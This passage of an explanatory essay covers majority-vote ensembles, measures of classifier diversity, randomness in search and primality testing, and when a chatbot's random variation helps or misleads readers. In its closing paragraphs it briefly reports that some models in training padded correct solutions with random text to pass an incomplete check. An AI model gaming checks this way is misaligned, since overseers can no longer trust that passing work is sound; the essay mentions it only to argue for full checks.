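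Developers also can't separate good diversity from bad without knowing the right answers. Brown and Kuncheva write that it is difficult to recommend a straightforward way to use their formula in an algorithm. The formula is better suited to analysing votes on questions with known answers, where a developer can directly measure how often the majority is right.

In Brown and Kuncheva's own experiment, unlike on the ring, the more able groups won. The programs had to sort points on a tilted chessboard into two classes, and each program was a random straight line that did slightly better than chance. Brown and Kuncheva drew voting groups of up to 1,001 lines from this pool, and other groups from a pool of more accurate lines. The groups from the weaker pool gained more from voting, but their error never fell as low as that of the groups from the stronger pool.

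Other researchers have had trouble finding a single number that predicts how well a group will vote. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* examined ten measures and noted that there was no generally accepted definition of diversity. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* challenges earlier work that found no clear link between such measures and a group's performance, but it also says that it is poorly understood which measures predict best.

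### When randomness helps

Randomness can help a search that is stuck. The team on the small ring stopped at 83 and could not reach the 90. Suppose it repeatedly tries another position at random and moves there only if the value is higher. Each try has a one in nine chance of finding the 90, so the team has about a nine in ten chance of finding it within twenty tries. It can never end up below 83. If it had to accept the first random position whatever its value, it would end up at about 50 on average.

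The check therefore makes randomness safe, as it does in primality testing, which Thompson gives as an example of a successful random algorithm. To test whether a large number is prime, a program can pick other numbers at random and run a calculation with each. In a common version, each calculation has at least a three-in-four chance of detecting a number that isn't prime, so the chance that ten calculations all fail to detect it is less than one in a million. The random choices affect only which calculations the program runs, and a prime number passes every one.

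A little randomness can help a group even when its members already know of a good solution. In Wu's simulations in *Better than best* (2024), agents who chose at random among the solutions better than their own could outperform agents who always followed the best one available. Presumably the group keeps a wider range of solutions when its members don't all copy the same leader. The agents' choices were only partly random, since they could still tell which solutions were better than their own.

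Someone who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism can't reject a wrong answer without already knowing the right one. If the chatbot says yes one time in ten for the sake of variety, one reader in ten gets a false answer and has no way of noticing. More attempts help only if a reliable check compares them before the reader sees the result. The check must also cover the whole answer, or a model can add random text to a correct solution, as some did in training.

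A chatbot can use randomness to try several approaches to a mathematics problem, then show only a solution that passes a check. If no reliable check exists, it should tell the reader how uncertain the answer is. Telling every reader that experts consider something 60 percent likely is more informative than randomly answering yes to six readers in ten. Random variety is much less risky when the reader can easily check the results. For example, someone who asks for ten company slogans can read them all in a minute and discard the bad ones.
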